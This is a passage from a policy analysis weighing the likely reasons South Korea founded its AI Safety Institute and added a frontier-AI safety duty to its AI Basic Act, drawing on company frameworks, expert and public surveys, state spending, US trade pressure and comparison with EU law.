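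The emphasis on helping national companies was at least partly South Korea's own. One of the three goals in the October plan was to support Korean AI companies in making their products safe. Kim told the opening ceremony that the institute was "not a regulatory body" and would reduce the risks that held back Korean companies in global competition. In San Francisco, he had already discussed with European officials how companies that complied with Korean rules might gain exemptions from European ones, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024). He also hoped that the AI Basic Act would be compatible with the EU's law. In January 2025, he was planning a risk management system with LG, Naver, Kakao and others, partly to help them overcome barriers to entry abroad, according to Asia Economy's *AI Safety Research Director*. Korea AISI's website still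 describes making Korean AI companies more competitive as part of the institute's purpose.

The partnership that began at the ceremony had a similar character. Twenty-four organisations signed up to work with the institute on a framework for managing risks, on policy research and on safety technology:

- 13 companies, including Naver, Samsung Electronics, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, and start-ups such as Wrtn Technologies and Liner
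- six university centres, among them those of Seoul National University and KAIST, a science and technology university
- five other public bodies, including SPRi

The members were all Korean. None of the American developers that had made the Seoul commitments joined, although their models were the most capable on the Korean market. The National Human Rights Commission and the civil society groups that had been lobbying the Assembly about AI did not join either.

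This design supports the champions explanation more than the director's remarks alone would, since helping companies was official policy before he took the job. But it is weak evidence that companies caused the founding, because MSIT would probably have made any new institute useful to them. The evidence for the ambition explanation is similarly limited. Minister Yoo Sang-im, Lee's successor, called safety a prerequisite for sustainable AI development and hoped that the institute would represent the Asia-Pacific region, but a government with those hopes also had reasons to found an institute in 2023 or 2025.

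The institute's agenda covered more risks than its staff could handle, from biased or false answers to cyberattacks, AI weapons, models that copy themselves and superintelligence. The first evaluations Kim said he had money for concerned deepfakes, which had caused public anger that summer but were hardly a frontier risk. The low priority of frontier risks suggests that fear of the most advanced models was not the main reason for creating the institute.

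### The summit and the foreign example as official reasons

Officials repeatedly described the institute as a follow-up to the Seoul summit and pointed out that other countries already had one. The launch release begins with the summit and quotes Yoon's pledge. Korea AISI's recruitment page, *AISI Career*, describes the institute's work as "in line with the Seoul Declaration". Both go back to the same announcement in May, so they count as roughly one piece of evidence. The release also overstates what the summit asked for. According to the release, the leaders emphasised the importance of establishing safety institutes, but the Declaration gave governments a choice.

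The example of institutes abroad was arguably a more basic reason than hosting the summit. Lee cited it in November 2023, before South Korea had hosted its summit. Yoon pledged to join a network of institutes, which presupposes that other countries had them. At the South Korean institute's opening, Yoo Sang-im listed the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Canada as countries that had founded institutes within a year. Japan had opened its institute in February 2024 and Canada had announced one in April, though neither was preparing to host a summit.

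The hosting explanation still passes its hoop test, because neither the minister's speech at Bletchley nor his report on it mentioned an earlier plan for an institute. The other evidence on timing is suggestive, though no single piece is decisive. The April plan left the institute out, the presidential office did not know on the day of the pledge where the institute would be, and the first staff were on loan. Each fact suggests that the government decided late and with the summit in mind, and together they make a fairly strong case that hosting determined when South Korea committed itself.

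No smoking-gun evidence has emerged. At least the milder form of the foreign-pressure explanation, in which South Korea followed an example without being forced to, passes the same hoop test, because the British and American plans were public before Lee promised his review.

South Korea would probably still have founded an institute if another country had hosted the May 2024 summit. The next obvious occasions to announce one would have been the San Francisco meeting in November and then the French summit in February 2025. Hosting may therefore have brought the institute forward by a few months to a year, enough for it to open in 2024.

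## Company positions, expert surveys and state spending

The champions and ambition explanations both propose a domestic trigger. They are easy to confuse because a government that wants Korean frontier models has to support the companies that build them. If the champions explanation is right, there should be requests or concessions from companies before the Assembly's science committee settled the text in November 2024, whereas the ambition explanation implies a new decision to build frontier models before the safety steps.

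### Whether the large companies wanted a law

The champions explanation has two opposite versions. In one, large companies resist duties and use their influence to keep them weak. In the other, they welcome light rules because these can bring certainty, state support and foreign sales. An account that switches between the two can explain any law, since weak duties would show that the companies resisted successfully and strict ones that they wanted to look trustworthy. Resistance can explain why South Korea's duties are narrow but not why they exist, so only the version in which companies wanted rules, or at least stopped objecting, is worth testing as an explanation of the timing.

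Industry opposed the high-risk requirements in the 2023 bill. Around the time of the Seoul summit, industry leaders argued that overly strict rules could stifle innovation, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea’s Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit*.

Five days after the Act passed, the Korea Internet Corporations Association, whose members include Naver and Kakao, published a paper titled "Promotion Laws That Block Industry". The Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development* summarises its objections. The association found the definition of high-impact AI too vague for a company to apply early in development. It objected that the ministry could open an investigation on the basis of a simple complaint, and that the law imposed many duties but offered little technical or financial help. It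 also thought South Korea had followed the European model while the United States and Japan left their companies freer. None of the reported objections concerns the frontier clause.

In April 2025 the association's chairman, Park Sung-ho, went further and asked the government to postpone the Act by three years, as The Asia Business Daily's *K-Internet Chairman Calls for Postponement of AI Basic Act Regulations* reported. His request suggests that the association's largest members were not the main force behind the duties, although a trade association will object to almost any law that binds its members.

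The best evidence for the other version is that Bae Kyung-hoon of LG asked for a minimal set of standards, because he did so in September 2024, two months before the committee merged the bills. But his request is ambiguous, since a company that expects a law whatever it does will ask for a minimal one even if it didn't want a law.

Some in the business world wanted the bill passed. *Legislature still sitting on the AI Basic Act* (2024), a press editorial from two weeks before the summit, complained that stalled lawmaking was holding back the country's industry. In March 2025 the free-market think tank CFE described a mixed reaction in *AI 기본법에 따른 혁신과 규제 사이의 방향* (2025). Companies were glad that the law had reduced uncertainty and expected more state support, but they feared that officials would apply the high-impact category broadly. They mostly liked the promotional part of the law. A company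 that wants subsidies and a predictable ministry may accept safety duties in return, and that is probably the most realistic form of the champions explanation. It would explain why industry did not stop the Act, but not why anyone put a frontier clause into it.

Bae, who as an executive had asked for minimal standards, became science minister in 2025 and now runs MSIT, the ministry that administers them. His appointment could have affected how MSIT wrote the enforcement decree, but not the 2024 vote.

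### Naver's safety policy

Naver's record is the most detailed of any large Korean company, and its safety work began well before the summit. The company published ethical principles for AI in 2021. Since that year it has run a red team, which attacks the company's own models to find their weaknesses, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver HyperCLOVA X Scores Higher in Safety Evaluation Than Other LLMs*. In 2022 it added an internal process for consulting on ethics. According to NAVER (2024), the company's account of its approach to safety, it also took part in the Bletchley summit in November 2023 and opened an AI safety research centre, the Future AI Center, in January 2024.

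Other companies had comparable bodies by the time Korea AISI opened. Maeil Business Newspaper mentions an ethics committee and an ethics office at LG AI Research, and teams that manage AI risks at SK Telecom. SPRi's *Corporate Efforts for Responsible AI and Implications* (2024) found that Korean companies typically ran councils to align their affiliates, and that they had guidelines on fairness but few practical measures for it.

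Naver published its most specific policy, an AI Safety Framework, on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after it signed the Seoul commitments at the summit. The framework was the first in South Korea, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework*. It covers two dangers, which Naver calls loss of control and misuse.

For loss of control, Naver promised to evaluate frontier AI every three months, and sooner if a system's performance had increased sixfold. For misuse, the company considers whether a system has a general or a special purpose and how much it needs safeguards. As NAVER (2024) sets out in the text of the framework, this gives four cases:

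| Purpose | Little need for safeguards | Great need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| General | Release the system and monitor it | Withhold it until further safety measures are in place |
| Special, such as biochemical work | Open it only to authorised users | Do not release it |

Naver's framework also accepts the amount of computing used in training as an indicator of what a system can do. Jeong Jeom-sik's bill, which contains the first documented computing threshold in the Assembly, dates from the same few weeks. The idea was evidently familiar to at least one large Korean developer by then, but no document connects the two texts. Jeong's drafters did not need to get the idea from Naver, because the EU and the United States had already set numerical thresholds.

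In August 2024 Naver described its model HyperCLOVA X as a frontier model. Under that classification, the model would have needed quarterly checks. The government later found no model anywhere that met the criteria of Article 32. Naver had therefore publicly committed to more than the law would require of it, and had little reason to oppose the frontier clause.

Naver had a commercial reason to look safe. It announced the framework as part of its plan to sell "Sovereign AI" abroad, meaning models built with foreign governments and companies to suit their own languages and cultures. Its chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, said that understanding a local culture affects a model's safety as well as its performance. Foreign buyers might well want evidence of that safety. Naver's own framework could provide some without any Korean statute, and a state institute that tested its models could provide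 more. The export motive therefore explains Korea AISI better than it explains Article 32.

The order of events also makes it hard to separate Naver's interests from the influence of the summits. Naver attended the Bletchley summit, opened its centre two months later, signed in Seoul and published its framework the following month. It now calls the 2024 framework a "Beta" version, which would fit a text written quickly after a public promise. If the summits changed what Naver was willing to accept, South Korea's hosting was partly responsible for the company's consent, and the two explanations overlap.

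### What lobbying leaves on record

Naver, Kakao, LG, Samsung and SK Telecom are not known to have publicly requested a frontier clause before the vote. Under the smoking-gun test, this counts only slightly against the champions explanation, because large companies have other ways of reaching officials.

Ha Jung-woo (2024), then head of Naver's Future AI Center, listed his government posts in slides from April 2024, a month before the summit and two months before ETRI's president mentioned him as a possible head of the safety institute. He chaired the subcommittee on AI and data of a presidential committee on digital government, led its task force on large AI models for the public sector, and sat on an MSIT committee on strategic technologies. These posts gave him access to policymakers and the chance to comment informally on drafts, but they don't show what he asked for or whether anyone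 listened.

Most of the public statements also came after the committee settled the text. By then companies were trying to influence the decree, so they had a reason to exaggerate the burden. Their complaints from 2025 are poor evidence of what they wanted in the summer of 2024.

### Start-ups

Small companies were in a different position from Naver or LG. On 3 December 2025, seven weeks before the Act took effect, Startup Alliance, a start-up support organisation, published a survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups. Only 2% were carrying out a plan to comply with the Act, according to The Asia Business Daily's *98% of AI Startups "Unprepared for AI Basic Act"*. The unprepared companies were split evenly between those that did not know the details of the law and had not prepared (48.5%) and those that knew about it but had not done enough (48.5%).

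The start-ups also named the provision that they considered most restrictive:

| Provision | Share of start-ups |
|---|---|
| Certification of reliability and safety | 27.7% |
| Transparency about datasets | 23.8% |
| Designation and registration of high-risk AI | 17.8% |
| Labels on generative AI output | 15.8% |

These answers suggest that many respondents had only a rough idea of the law. Article 30 offers companies help with certification, and the Act calls for an overview of training data only when a company explains the results of high-impact AI. Start-ups complained most often about unclear standards, understandably, since the government had not finished the decree. The report recommended that the government define the computing threshold by model, but the frontier clause was not among the four provisions start-ups named most often. Very few of them could afford to train a model large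 enough to fall under it.

The survey results published in December may come from answers collected in September. Startup Alliance questioned 101 AI start-ups online between 10 and 19 September 2025 for a report in October. If the December results came from the same companies at the same time, those companies answered within two weeks of MSIT's first draft of the decree, and some may have prepared since. The Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of the World's First AI Framework Act* reported that start-up representatives still cited the 2% figure at a round table in January 2026, where Choi Ji-yeong of the Korea Startup Forum said that young companies often lack the staff to respond to new rules.

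Naver and Kakao's own association asked for a three-year delay, so it is unlikely that the two companies wanted the Act as a barrier to smaller rivals. The contrast between large and small companies could support a more cynical champions explanation, in which large firms favour regulation because it costs their smaller rivals proportionally more, and the law does apply to companies of every size, as the Stimson Center points out. But a survey from the end of 2025 can't settle the matter, since it measures how ready start-ups were for the law and not who wanted it a year earlier.

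### When the top-three goal appeared

The ambition explanation is better documented, because governments announce their goals. But the South Korean government already had such goals in 2019, when it was satisfied with a voluntary approach to AI ethics, so ambition does not easily explain why it added safety institutions in 2024.

The goal became more specific in 2024. In April, the public-private council started work on reaching the top three in AI. *Government launches 'AI Strategy Highest Level Council'* (2024), on a government website, describes plans for large research projects, training and networks built for AI. On 26 September, President Yoon opened the first meeting of the National AI Committee, which he chaired. *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024) lists the agenda as the direction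 of a national AI strategy, private investment plans and the use of AI in industry. That month's strategy also included a national AI computing centre.

Shortly before the Act passed, the president took personal charge of a goal that had until then been one of many in a ministry's plans. This partly answers the objection that a constant ambition cannot explain the timing. The change also came after the April plan and before the committee vote, which fits the explanation.

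Lee Jae Myung's government kept the goal of reaching the top three and created a successor committee in September 2025, which was still discussing how to promote the computing centre at its first meeting. *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the government's AI action plan for 2026 to 2028, divides the work into 12 fields, including computing, talent, models, defence, culture, regional industry and regulatory innovation. None has safety in its title, though some of the plan's tasks may involve it. If the government had regarded safety as essential to reaching the top three, it would probably have given safety its own field.

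### Spending and the sovereign model project

Large-scale funding for Korean frontier models came after the Act. The amounts below cover different things and partly overlap, so they can't be added up.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 710 billion won | Bringing AI into everyday life, such as health and care |
| February 2025 | More than $700 million | AI development, including a Korean large language model |
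| Early 2026 | 763.2 billion won | A fund for companies in AI, semiconductors, displays and other technologies |
| 2026 | 8.6 trillion won | Research and development on strategic technologies |
| From March 2027 | 4.7 trillion won (planned) | A frontier AI programme |

The government launched its national foundation model project in June 2025, six months after the Assembly passed the Act. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) describes the project as a competition to build "sovereign" AI models, which South Korea controls itself and which reach at least 95% of the performance of the leading global models. Five teams began the competition. The ministry eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026 and later let the start-up Motif Technologies join.

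In August 2026 it judged the four remaining teams. 최, 안 and 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개*, give the full scores:

| Team | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

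Motif lost its place despite having the best benchmark results. Its Motif 3 model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of AI performance. Lee Gyu-lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that, according to the ministry, this score made the model tenth in the world and the best from outside the United States and China. All four models scored above 31. The ministry preferred models that companies and the public could readily use. It promised the three surviving teams about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 processors for the second half of the year, up from around 768.

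Safety was not a separate scoring category, although the ministry praised LG's model for reliability and risk management. Under the ambition explanation, companies would accept testing in return for state chips and money. The praise for LG is slight evidence of this, but there is no sign that the ministry required companies to pass a safety evaluation to get the chips.

By the autumn the government doubted that the project could meet its original aim. Lee Gyu-lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, attributes this to rapid progress abroad, especially Anthropic's Claude Mythos. MSIT will choose two finalists in February 2027 and start the separate frontier programme in March. Choi Kyoung-jin, an AI policy researcher at Gachon University, said the first project had also aimed at the frontier of its day, "but today's frontier and next year's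 frontier are different". The lawmaker Han Dong-hoon was more critical, writing that American and Chinese models had been improving all along and that South Korea lacked a strategy.

### Whether ambition leads to safety rules

The spending record fits poorly with the ambition explanation. If the decision to build frontier models had triggered the safety institutions, the model project should have come first. But Korea AISI opened seven months before the project started, and the frontier clause became law two years before the government budgeted for a frontier programme. Supporters can fairly reply that the April 2024 plan already outlined the decision and that funding always comes later, but the safety research in that plan is very different from a legal duty.

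One can argue that industrial ambition led to safety measures because it created a need for public trust and for people who can test models. One can also argue that the safety clauses made a law promoting the industry more acceptable. The Act gave the state a legal basis for supporting the industry, and lawmakers could present the duties as a small part of the law. According to the Stimson Center, lawmakers like to say that 80–90% of the Act is about promotion, though counting its articles gives a much lower share.

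However, a duty that depends on computing power applies to the kind of model the state wants to build. LG AI Research said in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것* (안 and 서, 2026) that it had to enlarge its model greatly to compete with the leaders. SK Telecom's latest model has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion. Each such increase brings a Korean developer closer to falling under Article 32. A government concerned only with competing in AI would have left the clause out, or waited until it knew whether its own models would be covered.

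Ministers arguing for frontier AI seldom mention the need to regulate it. Bae warned in September 2026 that the gap between countries with and without frontier AI could become much wider. The next month he told the Assembly that South Korea needed the new programme to solve problems that had been out of reach and to respond to cybersecurity threats. He was treating the danger from powerful models as a reason to build one. Bae made both statements two years after the events of 2024 and under another president, so they are weak evidence about that year. They do show that a strong ambition to build frontier AI can easily coexist with little interest in restricting developers.

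Ambition therefore explains quite well why most of the Act promotes AI, and probably explains some of the urgency in passing it. It explains much less well why the Act includes a safety duty.

### What Korean experts thought about AGI safety

*AGI 안전 및 거버넌스 관행(practice)에 관한 국내외 전문가 인식 비교* (정, 2024), a survey from ETRI, helps show which safety measures the Korean AI community would have accepted. It asked 96 Korean experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. The respondents were AI developers and law and policy researchers.

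When asked which of five dangers most threatened human survival, 51.0% of respondents chose climate change, 27.1% nuclear war and 10.4% AGI, which ranked ahead of pandemics and asteroids. On a seven-point scale, 47.9% expected more benefits than risks from AGI, 28.1% expected more risks than benefits, and 24.0% expected an even balance. Respondents could also give up to three reasons why AGI was dangerous. Loss of control was the most common, with 20.7% of the answers, followed by disinformation with 13.5%.

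The main part of the survey listed 50 practices that an AGI developer might adopt, from internal audits to background checks. Respondents rated their agreement that developers should adopt each one, and 정 converted the answers to a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). She compared these with foreign experts' answers to the same 50 statements, which apparently come from *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, a 2023 survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain. The centre invited 92 leading experts from AGI laboratories, universities and civil society and received 51 responses.

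| Group of practices | Korean experts | Foreign experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 0.87 | 1.51 | 0.64 |
| External scrutiny | 0.97 | 1.42 | 0.45 |
| Deployment | 0.68 | 1.12 | 0.44 |
| After deployment | 1.43 | 1.71 | 0.28 |
| Information security | 1.33 | 1.53 | 0.20 |
| Communication | 1.09 | 1.22 | 0.13 |
| Risk management | 1.33 | 1.44 | 0.11 |

The Korean experts supported nearly everything, only less strongly. They gave a higher score than the foreign experts to just six of the 50 practices, such as managing risk across the whole organisation and avoiding hype. The largest differences concerned measures that would slow a developer down:

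| A developer should ... | Korean experts | Foreign experts |
|---|---|---|
| assess risks before deployment | 1.64 | 1.90 |
| report safety incidents | 1.29 | 1.72 |
| commission outside audits of models | 0.91 | 1.80 |
| have a substantial share of staff work on safety | 0.33 | 1.69 |
| register large training runs with the authorities | 0.29 | 1.06 |
| increase computing and data only gradually | −0.17 | 1.16 |
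| not release models far more capable than existing ones | −0.69 | 0.64 |

A developer that is behind can't catch up without making jumps, so the two negative scores are to be expected in a country that wants to join the leaders. Article 32 follows a similar pattern, since it requires risk assessment and incident response, which Korean experts favoured, and omits outside audits and limits on growth, about which they were lukewarm or hostile. This is some of the best support for a modest form of the ambition explanation, in which the desire to catch up determined what kind of safety duty South Korea could accept, but it doesn't explain why the country wanted one.

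The breakdown by profession is evidence against the idea that Korean developers pushed for safety rules. Among the foreign experts, staff of AGI laboratories were the most supportive of the 50 practices, averaging 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. In South Korea, developers averaged 0.83 and legal and policy researchers 1.23. Those working on AGI itself were the least supportive, at 0.72.

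Some of the gap between the countries must come from who answered. The foreign sample was small and included many people who work on AGI safety, some at companies that had already adopted several of the practices. The Korean sample included developers of ordinary AI systems. The foreign survey is also about a year older. ETRI published the Korean results on 31 December 2024, five days after the final vote on the Act, so they reflect opinion around that time and are unlikely to have influenced it. None of the 50 statements was about whether there should be a law.

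### Public opinion

The Korean public was optimistic on the whole. In June and July 2024, MSIT asked 765 people to weigh AI's potential benefits against its dangers. The Korea Times (2024) reported that 57% expected more benefits, 23.7% an even balance and 19.1% more dangers. If the sample was random, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, too small to change the overall result. But MSIT also promotes AI, and it ran the survey before the deepfake scandal of August.

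An international poll suggests that unease about AI had been growing. In 2023, 44% of South Koreans said they were afraid of AI products or services, 13 percentage points more than a year earlier, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'AI Index 2024' Report*. In the same poll, 66% saw more advantages than disadvantages in AI, and 82% expected it to change their daily lives within three to five years, the highest share among 31 countries.

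Public fear of AI is one of the few domestic conditions that clearly changed shortly before 2024. It rose as ChatGPT spread, and this increase would have made a law with some protections easier to defend than one that only promoted the industry. Lawmakers who read these polls would have seen that voters were nervous about AI but still wanted it.

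## Foreign rules, trade demands and allied institutes

Foreign governments could have led South Korea to create its safety institutions by demanding them, by making them useful to Korean exporters, or by providing a model that Korean officials and lawmakers chose to copy. The main candidates are the United States, a military ally that can threaten South Korea with tariffs, and the European Union, which has the most extensive AI law.

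### American trade demands

The US government has pressed South Korea hard over digital rules, so any demand for AI safety duties would probably appear in the same documents as those complaints. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) must report on foreign trade barriers by 31 March each year (USTR, 2026). The 2025 report listed 21 Korean barriers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US USTR Points Out 21 Korean Non-Tariff Barriers* (2025). In Korea Economic Institute's *Why South Korea Should Pursue a Digital Trade Deal with the U.S*, a former Korean trade official summarises the digital barriers, including limits on exporting map data, bills that would charge foreign content companies for using Korean networks, and proposed rules for large online platforms. Her summary does not include the AI Basic Act, which had passed three months before the USTR report.

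Some of these disputes are older than the Act. USTR had complained for years about map data, and by December 2024 South Korea had not approved any foreign company's application to export it. The Korean competition authority proposed its platform rules in December 2023. American trade officials were therefore watching Korean digital policy while the Assembly debated AI, but they are not known to have asked for anything in the AI bills.

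The earliest known American objection to the AI law dates from August 2025, when seven trade associations, including the US Chamber of Commerce, wrote to the commerce secretary before a summit between the two presidents. Their complaints included a "proposed" Korean AI law modelled on the EU's. The law had passed eight months earlier, though MSIT had not yet published its draft decree.

| Date | American document or action | Korean policies at issue | AI Basic Act |
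|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | USTR's annual report | Map data, network fees, platform rules, cloud certification | Not in the summary |
| August 2025 | Letter from seven trade associations | Platform bill, map data, cloud certification, AI law | Criticised |
| October 2025 | Technology agreement | Burdens on technology companies | Not named |
| November 2025 | Trade agreement | Network fees, platform rules, data transfers | Not named |
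| March 2026 | USTR's annual report | AI tenders, network security, encryption, map data | Not in press summaries |
| November 2026 | Industry list of remaining barriers | Public-sector cloud, competition cases, network fees, platform bills | Not named |

American coercion over online platforms in 2025 apparently led South Korea to regulate less, but nothing comparable happened over AI safety in 2024. In July 2025, USTR reportedly asked Seoul to promise not to introduce new digital restrictions, and President Lee's government refused. In August, President Trump threatened to retaliate against countries that regulated American technology companies. The trade terms in USTR's *The United States and Korea Agree to the Korea Strategic Trade*, from November, committed both governments to avoid "unnecessary barriers" in digital services, and named network fees and platform rules. The newspaper Kyunghyang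 Shinmun expected the government to put its platform bill on hold, although the bill had been one of Lee's campaign promises.

American complaints about Korean AI policy have since concerned industrial support more than safety. USTR added a section on AI infrastructure to its 2026 report, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* (2026). In it, USTR objects that in May 2025 MSIT let only Korean companies bid to supply high-performance processors and cloud services. A year after the trade agreement, the technology lobby group CCIA (2026), one of the seven signatories of the August letter, left the AI Basic Act out of its list of remaining barriers. Lee's *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity* (2026) reports that later that month USTR proposed tariffs of up to 15% on Korean goods because it believed Korean industrial policy contributed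 to excess manufacturing capacity.

The US Commerce Department did not ask South Korea to change the Act either, at least in its advice to exporters. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea Artificial Intelligence (AI) Basic Act* (2025) called the law both an opportunity and a potential regulatory challenge, and invited companies to send comments to MSIT. The agency's later *South Korea AI Basic Act* describes the Korean rules as flexible and distinct from "the more prescriptive EU model".

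American lobbyists attack foreign AI rules that they consider burdensome. In comments for USTR's 2026 report, the Consumer Technology Association (2025) criticised a draft regulation in Ecuador for requiring human supervision and detailed records, and urged Canada to weigh the risk of overregulating AI. In August 2026 a former White House official, Alexander Gray, advised South Korea not to follow the EU's path on digital regulation, according to *Ex-White House official urges South Korea to avoid excessive digital regulation* (Chiang, 2026). Any such pressure opposed the Act's duties and came after the Assembly had passed them.

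US trade pressure could have influenced the enforcement decree. MSIT published its draft on 12 November 2025, two days before the two governments released their trade agreement. The draft set a high computing threshold and allowed at least a year without fines. But Korean companies also wanted lenient rules, and no document shows that MSIT chose the threshold to satisfy the United States.

### Access to the European market

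Lawyers who describe the Korean Act as following the EU are applying the idea of the "Brussels effect". The law professor Anu Bradford used this term for the way EU rules spread to countries the EU does not govern, without any need for threats. Companies that want to sell in Europe adapt their products to its rules, and may then use the same standard everywhere. Some go on to ask their own governments for similar laws, so that domestic competitors have the same costs.

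A Korean company that sells AI in Europe must follow the EU's AI Act whatever Korean law requires. A similar law at home would spare it conflicting demands but would not exempt it from the European ones. In data protection, by contrast, the European Commission can recognise another country's privacy law as adequate, which makes it easier to transfer personal data there from the EU. It recognised South Korea's in December 2021. The AI Act has no general procedure of this kind, so South Korea had less to gain from copying it than from matching EU privacy law.

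Korean officials did hope for something similar. Korea AISI's director discussed possible exemptions with European officials in November 2024, but by then the Assembly's committee was about to settle the text of the Act. The internet companies' association also complained that South Korea had followed the European model. That complaint is hard to explain if the association's largest members had asked for European-style rules to help their exports.

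Rivalry with neighbouring economies explains even less. Japan and Taiwan, which compete with South Korea in electronics, had no comparable AI law in December 2024, so Seoul was not catching up with them. Access to the European market may have made the Act easier to defend, but probably did not prompt it.

### The high-impact list and European law

Imitation is a much better explanation for the high-impact rules. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, with special duties for "high-risk" systems. Korean lawmakers introduced their first bill with specific duties for "high-risk AI" seven months later. South Korea had borrowed from the EU before. According to the Korea Economic Institute, the government cites the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as a model for its privacy rules.

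The final lists overlap heavily. The European column below combines the AI Act's list of high-risk uses with the regulated products it also covers.

| Area | South Korea's AI Basic Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and drinking water | Yes | Yes |
| Transport | Yes | Road traffic; many vehicles fall under separate rules |
| Healthcare | Healthcare services and medical devices | Medical devices, emergency triage and access to public healthcare |
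| Nuclear facilities | Yes | No separate entry |
| Biometric data | In criminal investigations | More widely, including emotion recognition |
| Work | Hiring | Hiring, promotion, dismissal and monitoring |
| Finance | Loans | Credit scoring, life and health insurance |
| Public services | Decisions by public bodies | Mainly benefits, essential services and emergency calls |
| Education | Early childhood to secondary school | All levels, including universities and vocational training |
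| Other police work | No separate entry | Yes |
| Migration and border control | No separate entry | Yes |
| Courts and elections | No separate entry | Yes |

The Korean and European laws both put water supply, hiring, credit and school assessment into a single legal category and require risk management, human oversight and documentation for it. That combination is harder to explain as a coincidence than the inclusion of hospitals and power stations, which most countries regard as critical and Korean drafters could have thought of without European help. Like the European list, the Korean liability bill of 2023 also included immigration control.

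The differences suggest that lawmakers adopted only parts of the European model. The Act does not list policing in general, border control, the courts or elections, where the state is usually the one using AI. It also has no equivalent of the EU's bans on practices such as social scoring. In November 2024, "high-impact" replaced the European term "high-risk". A Canadian bill of 2022 had used "high-impact system" for a similar category, but there is no evidence that the Korean committee took the name from it.

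European law was therefore probably the main source of the categories and some of the duties. But Korean lawmakers had already borrowed the basic idea by the end of 2021, so foreign influence on the content doesn't explain why the Assembly didn't pass the rules until 2024. The EU's adoption of its own law that year may have helped, because supporters could cite a finished statute, and MSIT mentioned European precedents when it announced the Act. The failure of the previous bill in the old Assembly and the start of a new Assembly explain the delay at least as well.

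### The computing threshold

Two foreign rules from before the summer of 2024 may have been templates for the frontier clause. President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used a computing threshold to decide which developers had to report to the federal government. The EU used a lower threshold to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning their failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm.

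| | US executive order | EU AI Act | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Above 10^25 | 10^26 or more |
| Effect of crossing it | Duty to report | Presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can contest | One of three conditions for the safety duty |
| Main duties | Report on training, security and safety tests | Test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect against cyberattacks | Manage risks, monitor and respond to incidents, submit results |
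| Timing | Signed 30 October 2023; revoked 20 January 2025 | Final approval 21 May 2024 | Clause passed December 2024; number set January 2026 |

South Korea's 10^26 threshold probably goes back to Biden's order, either directly or through the Californian bill. In its November 2025 announcement, the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) said that it had considered "overseas regulatory trends" and gave the American standard of 10^26 as its example. President Trump had revoked Biden's order the day before South Korea promulgated the AI Basic Act, and the annex cites California's frontier AI law instead. However, MSIT's drafts already contained the threshold by mid-September 2025, before California's governor signed that law on 29 September.

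The duties look more European. Both the EU's law and Article 32 go beyond reporting and require developers to reduce risks and deal with incidents. Both also refer to the "cumulative" computation used in training, whereas the American order used the phrase "quantity of computing power". This is weak evidence of European influence, since "cumulative" is an obvious word for a running total. The combination of a computing threshold with risk and incident duties is better evidence, because the Seoul summit's government texts contained no such threshold.

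EU governments gave final approval to the AI Act on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened. Jeong Jeom-sik had filed his bill by 1 July. The bill's date therefore does not show whether the summit or the European law influenced it, but its content suggests the European law did. Jeong's drafters could have known the European threshold for months, since the European Parliament had approved the text in March.

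No known document shows Jeong or his staff consulting the EU's law, but imitation of foreign rules explains the frontier clause better than any of the domestic explanations does. It explains both why anyone proposed a computing threshold and why the proposal came in 2024. Neither foreign threshold was binding before October 2023, and the Korean bills of 2021 to 2023 contain nothing similar.

### Whether the resemblance is superficial

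*Korea’s New AI Law*, by Lee-Makiyama, Parc and Lozano, rejects the idea that South Korea copied the EU. Written for the European Centre for International Political Economy, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, the paper calls the similarities "merely superficial" and compares the Act to American executive orders that encourage the use of AI.

Lee-Makiyama and colleagues base their case on how the two laws work in practice. The EU bans some uses of AI and requires many high-risk systems to pass a formal assessment before sale, in some cases by an outside body. South Korea bans no uses and mostly intervenes after a product is on the market. Its law combines duties with industrial support, and its fines are tiny compared with the EU's, which can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. They also think Korean officials can amend failed experiments more easily than European officials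 can.

These differences are large and would affect a Korean company immediately. The article exaggerates some of the other contrasts. It says that the Act contains no specific duties on transparency or record-keeping, but later describes the duty to tell users about AI, and Article 34 of the Act requires operators of high-impact AI to keep documents. It also compares the Korean law with a European directive on AI liability, which was only a proposal that the Commission decided in 2025 to withdraw.

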